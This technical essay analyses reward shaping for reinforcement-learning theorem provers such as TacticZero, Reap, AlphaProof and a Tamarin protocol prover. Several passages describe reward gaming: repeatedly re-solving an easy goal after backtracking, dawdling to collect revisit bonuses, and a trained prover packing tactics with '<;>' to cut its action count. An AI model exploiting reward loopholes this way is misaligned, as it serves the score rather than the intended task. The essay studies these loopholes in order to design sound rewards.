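A tree search can drop a line of tactics and continue from any open node without undoing the steps in between. In *TacticZero* (Wu, Walder and colleagues, 2021), which works in the HOL4 proof assistant, the learner itself decides when to do this. The state is a list of "fringes", each a set of goals that would prove the theorem if all of them were proved. The learner picks a fringe and a tactic for its first goal. If the tactic succeeds, the system copies the fringe, replaces that goal with the new subgoals and adds the copy to the list. The old fringe stays available. The attempt ends when a fringe has no goals left or after 50 actions.

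The trained prover solved 132 of 268 test theorems. When it kept its trained choice of tactics but always worked on the latest fringe, it solved 112. The best of eight fixed depth-first and breadth-first strategies solved 116. So being able to go back to earlier fringes helped, at least when the prover had learned when to do it.

The system also rewards progress. A proof earns 5, or 15 if the prover rarely proves the theorem, and a failed attempt earns −5. Along the way, the prover gets 0.1 for creating new subgoals, 0.2 for solving one and −0.1 for anything else. Wu and colleagues included the −5 penalty to discourage irrelevant progress.

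The penalty may not be large enough to discourage solving the same goal repeatedly. Suppose a theorem splits into an easy goal and a very hard one. The prover can solve the easy goal, return to the fringe where it is still open, and solve it again. If the system keeps duplicate fringes, splitting the theorem once and solving the easy goal 49 times earns 9.9 before discounting, or 4.9 after the penalty, which is about as much as proving an easy theorem. Solving the easy goal once and spending the remaining 48 actions on failed tactics earns −9.5. The trained prover evidently did not settle on repeating the easy goal, since it beat every fixed strategy, but the incentive exists on hard theorems.

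Rewarding each tactic by the change in a potential doesn't remove the incentive to backtrack and solve the same goal again. Suppose a critic scores the original theorem 0.3, the fringe with both goals 0.4, and the fringe with only the hard goal 0.6. With γ = 1, solving the easy goal earns 0.2, and solving it again after each return earns another 0.2. Each reward is a potential difference, but with backtracking the attempt is no longer a single sequence of states. The trainer adds the score of the fringe with both goals once, when the prover first reaches it, but subtracts that score every time the prover solves the easy goal from there.

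One remedy is to treat the jump back as an action with its own reward. Going back from 0.6 to 0.4 then earns −0.2, which cancels the gain. The other is to make the whole tree the state and define the potential on trees, for example as the score of the best open node. The tree's potential then goes from 0.3 to 0.4 to 0.6 as the prover splits the theorem and solves the easy goal. Solving that goal again earns nothing, because the best score in the tree is still 0.6.

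The best-node potential has two weaknesses. If it counts open goals, it gives no credit before the proof is complete, because the original theorem is a single goal and every unfinished proof has at least one. If it uses a critic's scores, one overrated dead end can block credit for other branches. For example, if the dead end scores 0.9, work on other branches earns nothing until one of them scores above 0.9. A search that closes nodes once it has run out of tactics for them would eventually remove the dead end, but the potential would then fall and the prover would lose the credit it had gained by reaching that node.

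*DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (2024) combines the text state with a tree. The model resumes the unfinished proof at a chosen node, writes the rest, and sends the result to Lean. If the proof isn't complete, the system adds the tactics it keeps to the tree as a path of new nodes. A single action can therefore add many nodes. A potential on trees can handle this because the shaping reward depends only on the tree before and after the action.

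### Rewarding the best result so far

In a tree that never closes a node, the best score can never fall. Some designers apply the same idea without a tree by rewarding a learner whenever it beats its best result so far in the attempt and not penalizing it for falling back.

*Exploratory Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning* (Barrett, Clements and colleagues, 2019) does this for Max-Cut, the problem of choosing a set of points in a network to maximize the total weight of the links between that set and the rest. The learner can add or remove any point at any time, and its main reward is the amount by which it beats the best total so far.

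The next table shows this kind of reward for a prover with an undo action. The critic scores the starting state 0.3, and γ = 1.

| Action | Critic's score afterwards | Best score so far | Reward for a new best | Change in the critic's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0.3 | 0.3 | | |
| Tactic A | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Undo | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Tactic A again | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.2 |
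| Tactic B | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Give up | 0 | | 0 | −0.6 |
| Total | | | 0.3 | −0.3 |

After the undo, the prover is back in its starting tactic state but has gained a reward of 0.2, so the reward for a new best fails the loop test. Tactic A also earns 0.2 the first time and 0 the second time from the same tactic state, and no potential on tactic states can produce both rewards.

Defining the state as the tactic state plus the best score so far solves this. Φ is then the best score, and the reward for a new best is the change in Φ. When the prover gives up, the best score must be reset to 0, which earns −0.6 and brings the total to −0.3, or −Φ(start). The prover can still retreat without penalty during the attempt, because the deduction comes only at the end. With γ below 1, the reward must be γ times the new best score, minus the old one, so a tactic that leaves the best at 0.5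 earns −0.005 when γ = 0.99.

If the trainer does not clear the record, a worse prover can score higher than a better one, just as strategy B scored higher than strategy A when failed attempts kept their last potential.

Barrett and colleagues do not clear the record, because the best set found at any point is the answer they want. For a prover, however, even the best unfinished proof is useful only if it leads to a finished one.

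Their learner takes as input how far it is below its best total and how many steps remain, partly so that the reward depends only on what the learner can observe. In their experiments, the learner did worse without either these inputs or the reversible actions than an earlier program that could only add points. A prover with an undo action may likewise need its best progress so far and its remaining budget as inputs to benefit from undoing.

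### Potentials that depend on history

The best score so far and Okudo and Yamada's count of subgoals reached are both potentials that depend on how the prover reached its current position. Okudo and Yamada's proof replaces the state with the list of all states visited, which is already fixed when the learner chooses its next action. The proof sums rewards over infinitely many steps, so for finite attempts the trainer also has to apply the rule for endings.

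Forbes and colleagues allow the potential to depend on anything that has happened so far, including earlier attempts in training. They test a history-dependent bonus in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, using a small grid world where a learner has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. The bonus for the nth visit to a position is 0.025/n. The learner can collect the bonus again without moving by turning left and then right. The second visit earns 0.0125, while waiting one step loses at most 0.005 of the final reward when γ = 0.995.

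Learners with this bonus settled on routes of 62 steps. When the trainer took back each bonus ten steps later, they settled on routes of about 38 steps, because they no longer had an incentive to dawdle. Learners without any bonus never learned to reach the goal reliably within the limit of 640 steps, so the bonus was necessary in this test. When the trainer instead took back all the bonuses on the last step, learners settled on routes of 51 steps if it had first subtracted the average bonus from each one, and did not learn if it had not.

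In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) extend the state to include everything the learner has experienced during training. They prove that if a potential on this history is bounded and never falls, it cannot change which policy is best once learning has converged. Intuitively, such a potential must eventually level off, after which it no longer favors any action. One of their examples is the number of different positions visited since training began.

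For a prover, the potential could be the best critic score reached so far on each theorem. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.8 would earn 0.5 once in training, and later attempts that reached 0.8 would earn nothing. Since failed attempts could not collect this reward repeatedly, the trainer would not have to reset the record after each one. However, a single reward may be too little for the prover to learn from. The result also concerns the end of training, which a prover with a limited budget may never reach. With γ below 1, the potential still adds a small penalty per tactic after it levels off, which favors short attempts if the trainer sums the rewards of each attempt separately.

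### When the text and the state disagree

A critic scores a tactic state from its printed text, which does not correspond exactly to the state. For example, *intro h* and *intro hpq* lead to the same goal with different names for the hypothesis, but a language model might score one 0.4 and the other 0.6.

Whether this matters depends on which states the system treats as the same. *Automated Theorem Proving in Intuitionistic Propositional Logic by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines the state as the set of statements that remain to be proved, regardless of the route that led to them. *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving* (2018) identifies each search node by the sequence of inferences that produced it, so the same goals can appear as two nodes. If each route has its own node, a critic can score the two nodes differently without breaking the shaping guarantee, because each node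 still has a single score.

Problems arise when a system merges the two versions of a state but scores them differently. If the trainer adds 0.6 when the prover arrives at one version and subtracts 0.4 when it leaves the other, the prover gains 0.2 on every pass. A trainer can prevent this by converting each state to a standard form, with fixed names and a fixed order of hypotheses, before scoring it. Reusing the arrival score on departure also works, as it does for a critic that changes during training.

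Different states can also look identical when printed. By default, Lean prints numerals without their types, so the goal 1 / 2 = 0 looks the same for natural numbers and real numbers. It is true for natural numbers, where division rounds down, and false for real numbers. A critic that receives only this text must give both states the same score. Shaping still preserves the optimal policies because each state has a single score, but the score cannot help the prover avoid the unprovable goal. Hypotheses often reveal the types, so this problem is less common than the example suggests.

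### Repairing whole drafts

A prover that rewrites its whole proof in response to Lean's messages can recover from its first error. The repair loop resembles either undo or tree search, depending on which drafts the system lets the prover revise.

If the prover always revises the latest draft, the loop is closer to the tactic state with undo, although the prover returns to an earlier draft only if it happens to write it again. The negative of the draft's error count is a potential, provided the trainer also penalizes the errors in the first draft. If the prompt contains all earlier drafts, the state is a growing record that never repeats exactly, but a later draft can still correct an earlier mistake.

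If the system stores the drafts and lets the prover choose which one to revise, the loop is a tree search. Scoring only the chosen draft then allows repeated credit again. The prover can turn a draft with five errors into one with two, earn a reward of 3, return to the first draft and earn 3 again. A potential for this system has to score the whole collection, for example by the fewest errors in any stored draft.

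Counting the fewest errors so far also removes the penalty for setbacks when the prover always revises the latest draft. For the earlier sequence of drafts with 5, 2, 4 and 0 errors, the prover receives rewards of +3, 0 and +2 for the three rewrites, so it gets no penalty for going from two errors to four.

The closest experiment on such rewards comes from outside theorem proving. *The Time Value of Evolution* (Siper, Khalifa and Togelius, 2026) trained a controller that decides how boldly a language model should rewrite a trading program at each of eight steps. The state includes the current program, the best score so far and the number of steps used. One version credited each rewrite with all later improvements in the best score, and the other only with the immediate change in the program's score. The version that credited later improvements recovered from 48.0% of its setbacks, against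 39.9% for the other. On market data that neither had used, it averaged a Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 1.32, against 0.86 for the other.

The two versions differ both in how far ahead they assign credit and in whether they penalize setbacks, so the gain may come from the longer horizon alone. Like Barrett and colleagues, Siper and colleagues keep the record at the end, so anyone who used the Siper reward to train on Lean drafts would have to add a step to clear it.

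## Several goals at once: sums, products and the hardest branch

The shaping theorem assumes a single sequence of states, but many provers treat each open goal as a separate problem, so a proof attempt branches whenever a tactic leaves several goals. Whether the shaping rewards still cancel depends on how the trainer combines the branches' values into one number.

### AND nodes and OR nodes

A proof search tree has two kinds of node. An OR node holds one goal and a choice of tactics, only one of which has to lead to a proof. An AND node holds the goals that a single tactic produces, and the prover has to prove all of them. In the running example, the state after *intro h* is an OR node, *constructor* leads to an AND node, and the goals q and p below it are OR nodes.

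Separating the goals saves work. The system in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) splits Lean's tactic states into separate goals where possible, so that it can reuse a result for a goal wherever that goal recurs and search several goals in parallel.

But some goals depend on each other. Suppose the task is to find a natural number n with n > 3 and n < 5. A tactic can postpone the choice of n and leave the goals ?n > 3 and ?n < 5, where ?n is a *metavariable*, a blank that the prover fills in later. Filling it with 10 proves ?n > 3 but makes the other goal 10 < 5, which is false. HyperTree Proof Search therefore keeps goals that share a blank together. Reap is stricter and splits a list of goals only if none of them contains a blank.

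### Three ways to value several goals

Suppose a prover has a number for each goal at an AND node and needs one number for the node.

Adding the numbers for each goal suits amounts such as tactics or dollars, since two goals that need three and five tactics need eight in total. *LEVER* (Jain, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to costs in dollars. An AND node costs as much as all its subgoals together, an OR node costs as much as its cheapest option, and a goal known to be false has infinite cost. On one Putnam problem, the system estimated that the theorem would cost $0.72 to prove. Its first plan left three subgoals with a total estimated cost of $1.54, so it dropped the plan before working on any of them and drew up a cheaper one.

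If the values of open goals are probabilities, they can be multiplied, as in HyperTree Proof Search. A solved goal counts as 1, a goal with no valid tactics left counts as 0, and a critic estimates the chance of proving any other goal. If the critic gives two open goals 0.8 and 0.5, the estimated chance of proving both is 0.4. The product is correct only if success on one goal is independent of success on the other, which HyperTree Proof Search assumes for simplicity. If both goals depend only on the same trick, and the prover finds it half the time, the true chance of proving both is 0.5, but the product is 0.25.

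It can also keep only the number for the hardest goal. Hubert and colleagues do this in AlphaProof, where the return is minus the number of tactics on the longest branch. They call the sum the more natural choice, but they prefer the minimum return because it encourages the prover to split a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

The next table compares two ways of splitting a theorem. Each tactic succeeds with probability 0.9, and the numbers don't include the tactic that makes the split.

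| Split | Sum | Product | Hardest branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals of 6 tactics each | −12 | 0.28 | −6 |
| Goals of 10 tactics and 1 tactic | −11 | 0.31 | −10 |

The sum and the product favor the lopsided split because it needs fewer tactics overall. The hardest-branch rule favors the even split.

The rules also lead to different orders of work. AlphaProof works on the hardest unproved goal first. So does the system in *Aristotle* (2025), which treats proof search as a minimax problem, picking the most promising tactic and then the most challenging of the goals it leaves. Suppose an attempt on either of two goals takes 10 units of work, and the chances of success are 0.9 and 0.2. The prover tries the second goal only if it proves the first, so starting with the hard goal takes 12 units on average and starting with the easy one takes 19.

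### Reap's rule

Wang and colleagues apply the hardest-branch rule in Reap, which is open enough to show every step:

- Each tactic costs 1. The step from an AND node to one of its goals, a "focus edge", costs nothing because the prover applies no tactic there.
- An OR node's value is an average over the visits that the search has made to it.
- An AND node's value is the lowest value among its unsolved goals. Goals that the critic has not yet evaluated count as 0, as do solved goals, so a fully solved node has the value 0.
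- Goals that contain blanks stay together in one OR node.

The search turns values into scores as AlphaProof does, with a discount factor of 0.99, so goals that need three and five tactics score about 0.98 and 0.96. At an AND node it uses 1 minus the score, or 0.02 and 0.04, which directs it to the five-tactic goal. It also discards any tactic that leads back to a state already on the current path, to prevent loops.

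Wang and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on the proofs that this search found. With 32 attempts per problem, it proved 79.9% of the miniF2F test set, up from 62.3% before reinforcement learning. The value estimates, which predict the remaining work, had little effect on how many theorems it proved. Setting every estimate to 0 left the search with little beyond the policy's preferences and its own visit counts, but the model still solved 193 of the 244 problems, compared with 195 with the estimates. On the problems that both versions solved, the estimates shortened the average proof from 17.4 tactics to 16.5.

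A weakness of the unit cost is that the prover can reduce it by packing several tactics into one action. In Lean, *constructor <;> simp [h]* splits the goal and runs the simplifier on both parts in a single action, so the prover never reaches an AND node. Wang and colleagues found that the model learned to do this. Between the fourth and fifth stages of reinforcement learning, the share of actions containing *<;>* rose from 4.5% to 23.9%, and the average proof fell from 11.2 actions to 5.2. The search sent Lean 66.7% fewer tactics, but the time Lean spent on them fell by only 24.6%. Exact shaping would not discourage this packing, because the preference for fewer actions is part of the original objective.

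### Why sums keep the guarantee

Neither AlphaProof nor Reap adds a progress reward. If a trainer did, the three rules would behave differently.

Suppose γ = 1 and a tactic splits the state s into the goals g₁ and g₂. If the trainer sets the AND node's potential to the sum Φ(g₁) + Φ(g₂), the tactic earns an extra reward of Φ(g₁) + Φ(g₂) − Φ(s). The tactics below g₁ form an ordinary sequence that ends in a finished goal, whose potential is zero, so their extra rewards add up to −Φ(g₁). Those below g₂ likewise add up to −Φ(g₂). The total for the whole proof is therefore −Φ(s), whichever split the prover chose.

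The proof of p ∧ q → q ∧ p shows the cancellation. Let Φ be minus the number of tactics still needed, where each tactic applies one rule. After *intro h*, the potential is −3. *constructor* then creates two goals with potential −1 each, so the AND node has their sum, −2, and *constructor* earns +1. Each of the two *exact* steps also earns +1, for a total of 3.

The AND node's potential has to be this sum. If the trainer used the hardest goal's potential instead, *constructor* would earn +2 and the total would be 4. The error grows with the number of tactics the goals need, so a split into two goals that each need five tactics would earn 5 too much. The same problem arises if a critic reads the whole list of goals and returns a single score, since that score need not equal the sum of its scores for the separate goals. The trainer has to score each goal separately and add the scores.

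The rule for endings applies to every open goal, including those the prover has not started. Suppose g₂ has a potential of −4 and the prover gives up while working on g₁. The trainer added −4 at the split, and nothing has cancelled it since.

Adding the potentials of open goals works badly when they are critic scores between 0 and 1. Suppose a critic gives a theorem 0.5, and a tactic splits it into three goals that score 0.9 each. The AND node's potential is 2.7, so the split earns +2.2, and closing each goal then earns −0.9. The total is still −0.5, as potential-based shaping requires, but the immediate rewards encourage the prover to split goals and discourage it from closing them. Negative potentials that estimate the remaining work avoid this.

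The cancellation still holds when two goals share a lemma. If the prover has already proved the lemma for g₁, the branch below g₂ ends sooner. The only effect is that the sum overestimates the remaining work. Jain and colleagues point out that counting shared subgoals once would make it NP-hard to find the proof that takes the least work, so no known method would solve the problem efficiently in general. Their system counts each shared subgoal toward one of the plans that use it.

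### Why the hardest branch does not

Suppose a prover can choose between a tactic that splits a theorem into two goals, which need three and five tactics, and a seven-tactic proof with no split. Under the hardest-branch rule with γ = 1, splitting has value −1 − 5 = −6 and the alternative has value −7, so splitting is better. A critic gives the two goals potentials of 0 and −4, and the trainer assigns the lower one, −4, to the AND node.

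| | Goal that needs 3 tactics | Goal that needs 5 tactics | AND node (the lower number) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | −3 | −5 | −5 |
| Potential | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Value after shaping | −3 | −1 | −3 |

Apart from −Φ(start), which is the same for both choices, the split now scores −1 for the tactic, −4 for the potential of the AND node and −3 for the branches, a total of −8. The alternative has no branches, so its extra rewards cancel, and it still scores −7 and replaces the split as the prover's best choice.

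This happens because shaping shifts each branch by a different amount. The goal that needs three tactics now looks like the hardest branch, with a value of −3. But the AND node's potential came from the other goal, so it does not cancel the shift in this branch.

Giving the AND node a potential of −2 would fix this example, because the split would again score −1 − 2 − 3 = −6. But the designer would have to know the true values to find that number. The next table shows two cases in which the goals' potentials are −1 and −4.

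| True values of the goals | Values after shaping | Lower value after shaping | Lower true value | Potential the AND node needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 and −5 | −2 and −1 | −2 | −5 | −3 |
| −5 and −5 | −4 and −1 | −4 | −5 | −1 |

The goals' potentials are the same in both rows, but the AND node needs −3 in one and −1 in the other, so no formula based only on those potentials can give both values.

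Choosing the AND node's potential by hand for a single theorem still does not preserve the ranking of provers. Suppose the node has two goals with potentials −1 and −4. One prover needs five tactics for each goal, and another needs three for the first and six for the second. The hardest-branch rule takes the lower branch score, so the provers score −5 and −6, and the first is better. Shaping subtracts each goal's potential from its branch score, which gives the first prover −4 and −1 and the second −2 and −2. The lower scores are now −4 and −2, so the second prover ranks higher. Changing the AND node's potential cannot restore the order because it shifts both provers' scores equally.

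If all the goals at a node have the same potential, the problem disappears, because shaping then shifts every branch equally. But a potential that is the same for every goal gives no information about which goals are close to a proof.

All of the above assumes that only tactics earn shaping rewards. The trainer can fix this by also rewarding the step from the AND node to each goal, Reap's focus edge, with Φ(goal) − Φ(AND node). In the flip example, these rewards are 0 + 4 = 4 for the goal that needs three tactics and −4 + 4 = 0 for the goal that needs five, so the branches score 1 and −1 instead of −3 and −1. The lower score is now −1, and the split scores −1 − 4 − 1 = −6, its true value.

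This works for any potential at the AND node, because each path from the theorem to a finished goal is now a single unbroken sequence. Shaping lowers every path's total reward by exactly Φ(start), so the hardest path stays the hardest. The trainer has to total the rewards separately along each path and take the lowest total, instead of summing one list of rewards for the whole proof. The focus rewards by themselves teach the prover nothing, because it has to prove every goal at the node and so has no choice to make there.

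### Why products fail too

Shaping replaces a goal's chance of success p with p − Φ, and multiplying these differences gives odd results. For example, suppose every goal has a potential of 0.5 and the AND node has a potential of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

| Chances of proving the two goals | True product | Product after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.3 × 0 = 0 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.4 × −0.4 = 0.16 |

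The hopeless split now ranks above the good one, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. The AND node's potential adds 0.25 to both rows, so it does not change the order. Rewards on the focus edges do not help either, because they would replace each goal's potential with the AND node's and still leave a product of differences.

Logarithms turn a product into a sum, for which the guarantee holds. *Proving Theorems Recursively* (2024) describes a common search method that uses such a sum, always extending the state with the highest total log probability of the steps leading to it. But rewarding log probabilities in training changes the objective. Suppose one strategy leads equally often to states with a 0.9 and a 0.1 chance of a proof, and another always leads to a state with a 0.4 chance. The first proves more theorems, since its average chance is 0.5, but its average logarithm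 is −1.20, against −0.92 for the second. An attempt that is certain to fail would get minus infinity.

### Edge rewards in a protocol prover

A system for checking security protocols combines the hardest-branch rule with a set of extra rewards that its designers call reward shaping. Tamarin is a tool that analyzes protocols such as WPA2, which protects wireless networks. To prove that a protocol has a property, it searches for a counterexample and shows that every case ends in a contradiction. A step that produces several cases leads to an AND node. Cosler, Cremers and colleagues (2026), in *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs*, trained a network to guide this search and gave each step the reward

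R = −(1 + βb + αt + τh)

The 1 is AlphaProof's penalty for each step. The term b penalizes steps that raise the number of methods applicable next above the highest count on the current path. The term t grows with the time Tamarin takes for the step, up to a cap, and h is a fixed penalty for steps that exceed a time limit and succeed only on a longer retry. The Greek letters are weights. A step that leads to an AND node or ends a branch receives only the penalty of 1.

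None of the three penalties is a potential difference. The two-routes test applies directly because the search merges identical states reached in different ways. Usually 2–5% of states are shared, though in some protocols up to 25% are.

The time penalties fail the test because a slow route to a state is penalized more than a fast one with the same number of steps, and later rewards never cancel the difference. The penalties depend on wall-clock time, so the same step could earn different rewards on a busy computer and an idle one.

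The branching penalty isn't potential-based either. On one natural reading, it penalizes each rise in the number of applicable methods above the highest count so far. Suppose two routes lead to the same state, one through counts of 4, 9 and 6 and the other through 4, 5 and 6. The first is penalized for a rise of 5 and the second for a rise of 2, so the total penalty depends on the route. As with a reward for a new best score, a designer could make the penalty potential-based by adding the highest count so far to the state. The whole penalty would then have to be returned to the prover at the end of the attempt, which Cosler and colleagues' system does not do.

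These terms therefore change the objective. In the best runs, the weight on time was between 0.1 and 0.3. At 0.3, eight steps that all reach the time cap incur a total penalty of 10.4, so ten fast steps score better. Favoring fast steps is sensible because a single step on the largest protocols can take minutes, but the theorem does not justify it, so the designers have to defend it on its merits.

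The exemption for AND nodes is harder to defend. A slow step that splits a problem into cases counts as 1, while an equally slow step that does not split counts as up to 1.3. The hardest-branch rule also favors splits. A proof whose first step creates five cases of six steps each counts as 1 + 6 = 7, although it has 31 steps, so it ranks ahead of an eight-step proof with no splits.

The trained system does not seem to have exploited this much. On the WPA2 properties that both could prove, its proofs averaged 35 steps, against 904 for the shorter of the proofs from Tamarin's two standard heuristics. In the comparison with heuristics that experts had written for WPA2, the system's proofs averaged 52 steps and the experts' 82. On the 5G AKA protocol, the experts' proofs were shorter, at 73 steps against the system's 119. These results are for the whole system, so they do not show what each reward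 term contributed.

Cosler and colleagues kept the minimum but dropped AlphaProof's rule of working on the hardest goal first. One reason is specific to Tamarin, where for some properties a single successful case settles whether the property holds, so the easiest case is the best place to start. The other is that their network learns from every case the search finishes, even if the whole proof fails. In the earlier example with chances of 0.9 and 0.2, starting with the hard goal produces something to learn from 20% of the time, compared with 90% for the easy one.

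### One list of goals

A designer who wants both the guarantee and a progress reward can avoid branches by treating the whole list of open goals as one state, as *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (2026) does. The original theorem then applies to any potential function defined on these lists.

The potential can also be a product or a minimum. If a critic estimates the chances of proving two goals at 0.8 and 0.5, the list of goals can have the potential 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Closing the first goal raises the potential to 0.5 and earns a shaping reward of +0.1. The earlier problem with products arose because the trainer multiplied returns that already contained shaping rewards. Here the product only sets a state's potential, and the trainer adds up the rewards as usual.

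The drawback depends on the original reward. With a final reward of 1 and γ = 1, the objective stays the same, since the prover still has to prove every goal and length does not matter. With a reward of −1 per tactic, the return on a list is minus the total number of tactics rather than minus the length of the longest branch. The prover then prefers the lopsided split with 11 tactics to the even one with 12, which removes the incentive that led Hubert and colleagues to choose the minimum.

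When γ is below 1, discounting already distorts the reward for single steps, and waiting goals add to that distortion. If the potential is the sum over all goals and γ = 0.99, a waiting goal with a potential of −50 adds 0.5 to the reward for every tactic applied to another goal, even if the tactic achieves nothing.

When the state is a list of goals, the search may also prove the same goal q several times, because the list counts as a new state whenever the goals beside q differ. Jain and colleagues' results give an idea of how much separating the goals can save. They compared LEVER, which works on each subgoal in its own conversation, with an agent that keeps its whole proof attempt in one conversation. Both used the same language model and a budget of $3 per problem. On 80 hard Putnam problems, LEVER solved 96.3% at an average cost of $0.95, and the agent solved 80.0% at $1.44. LEVER wrote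 more text but read less than half as much, because its conversations were shorter. A list of goals would probably lose less than the agent did, because it doesn't include every past error message, as a conversation does.

### Scores that only guide the search

AlphaProof, Reap, LEVER and HyperTree Proof Search instead avoid the problem by keeping the estimates out of the reward, so any rule for combining them across several goals is safe.

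The estimates help some systems more than others. Reap solved only two more problems with them. In HyperTree Proof Search, replacing the critic's estimates with 0.5 for every open goal lowered the share of theorems proved from 57.4% to 52.2% on a test set in the proof assistant Metamath, and from 78.1% to 65.6% on a set of mathematical identities. With 0.5 everywhere, two open goals score 0.25 and three score 0.125, so the product reflected little more than the number of open goals.

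A badly trained critic can be worse than none. When the designers trained theirs to predict 0 for every goal that the search had not solved, the share of identities proved fell to 63.1%. They consider these targets too pessimistic. The product makes this worse, because one estimate near zero pulls the value of the AND node close to zero.

Under this approach a failed attempt gets no reward, which is the problem progress rewards were meant to solve. AND nodes offer a partial remedy. A goal proved below an AND node is a theorem in its own right, with a checked proof, so the prover can learn from it even if the rest of the attempt fails. Cosler and colleagues do this during the search. Unlike subgoal credit, this method trains the prover to imitate the proof of the goal and gives no reward for creating the goal, so a trivial side claim would teach the prover how to prove trivial claims but not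 to make them.

The evidence for this remedy is mixed. HyperTree Proof Search compared training on the shortest proofs of all solved goals with training on the shortest proof of the main theorem alone. Using all solved goals raised the share of identities proved from 71.3% to 78.1%. On Metamath, it raised the share from 57.4% to 58.8% on test theorems but lowered it from 68.6% to 65% on validation theorems. The choice of proofs mattered more than the choice of goals. Training on every proof of the solved goals, not only the shortest, reduced the share of identities proved to 40.6%.
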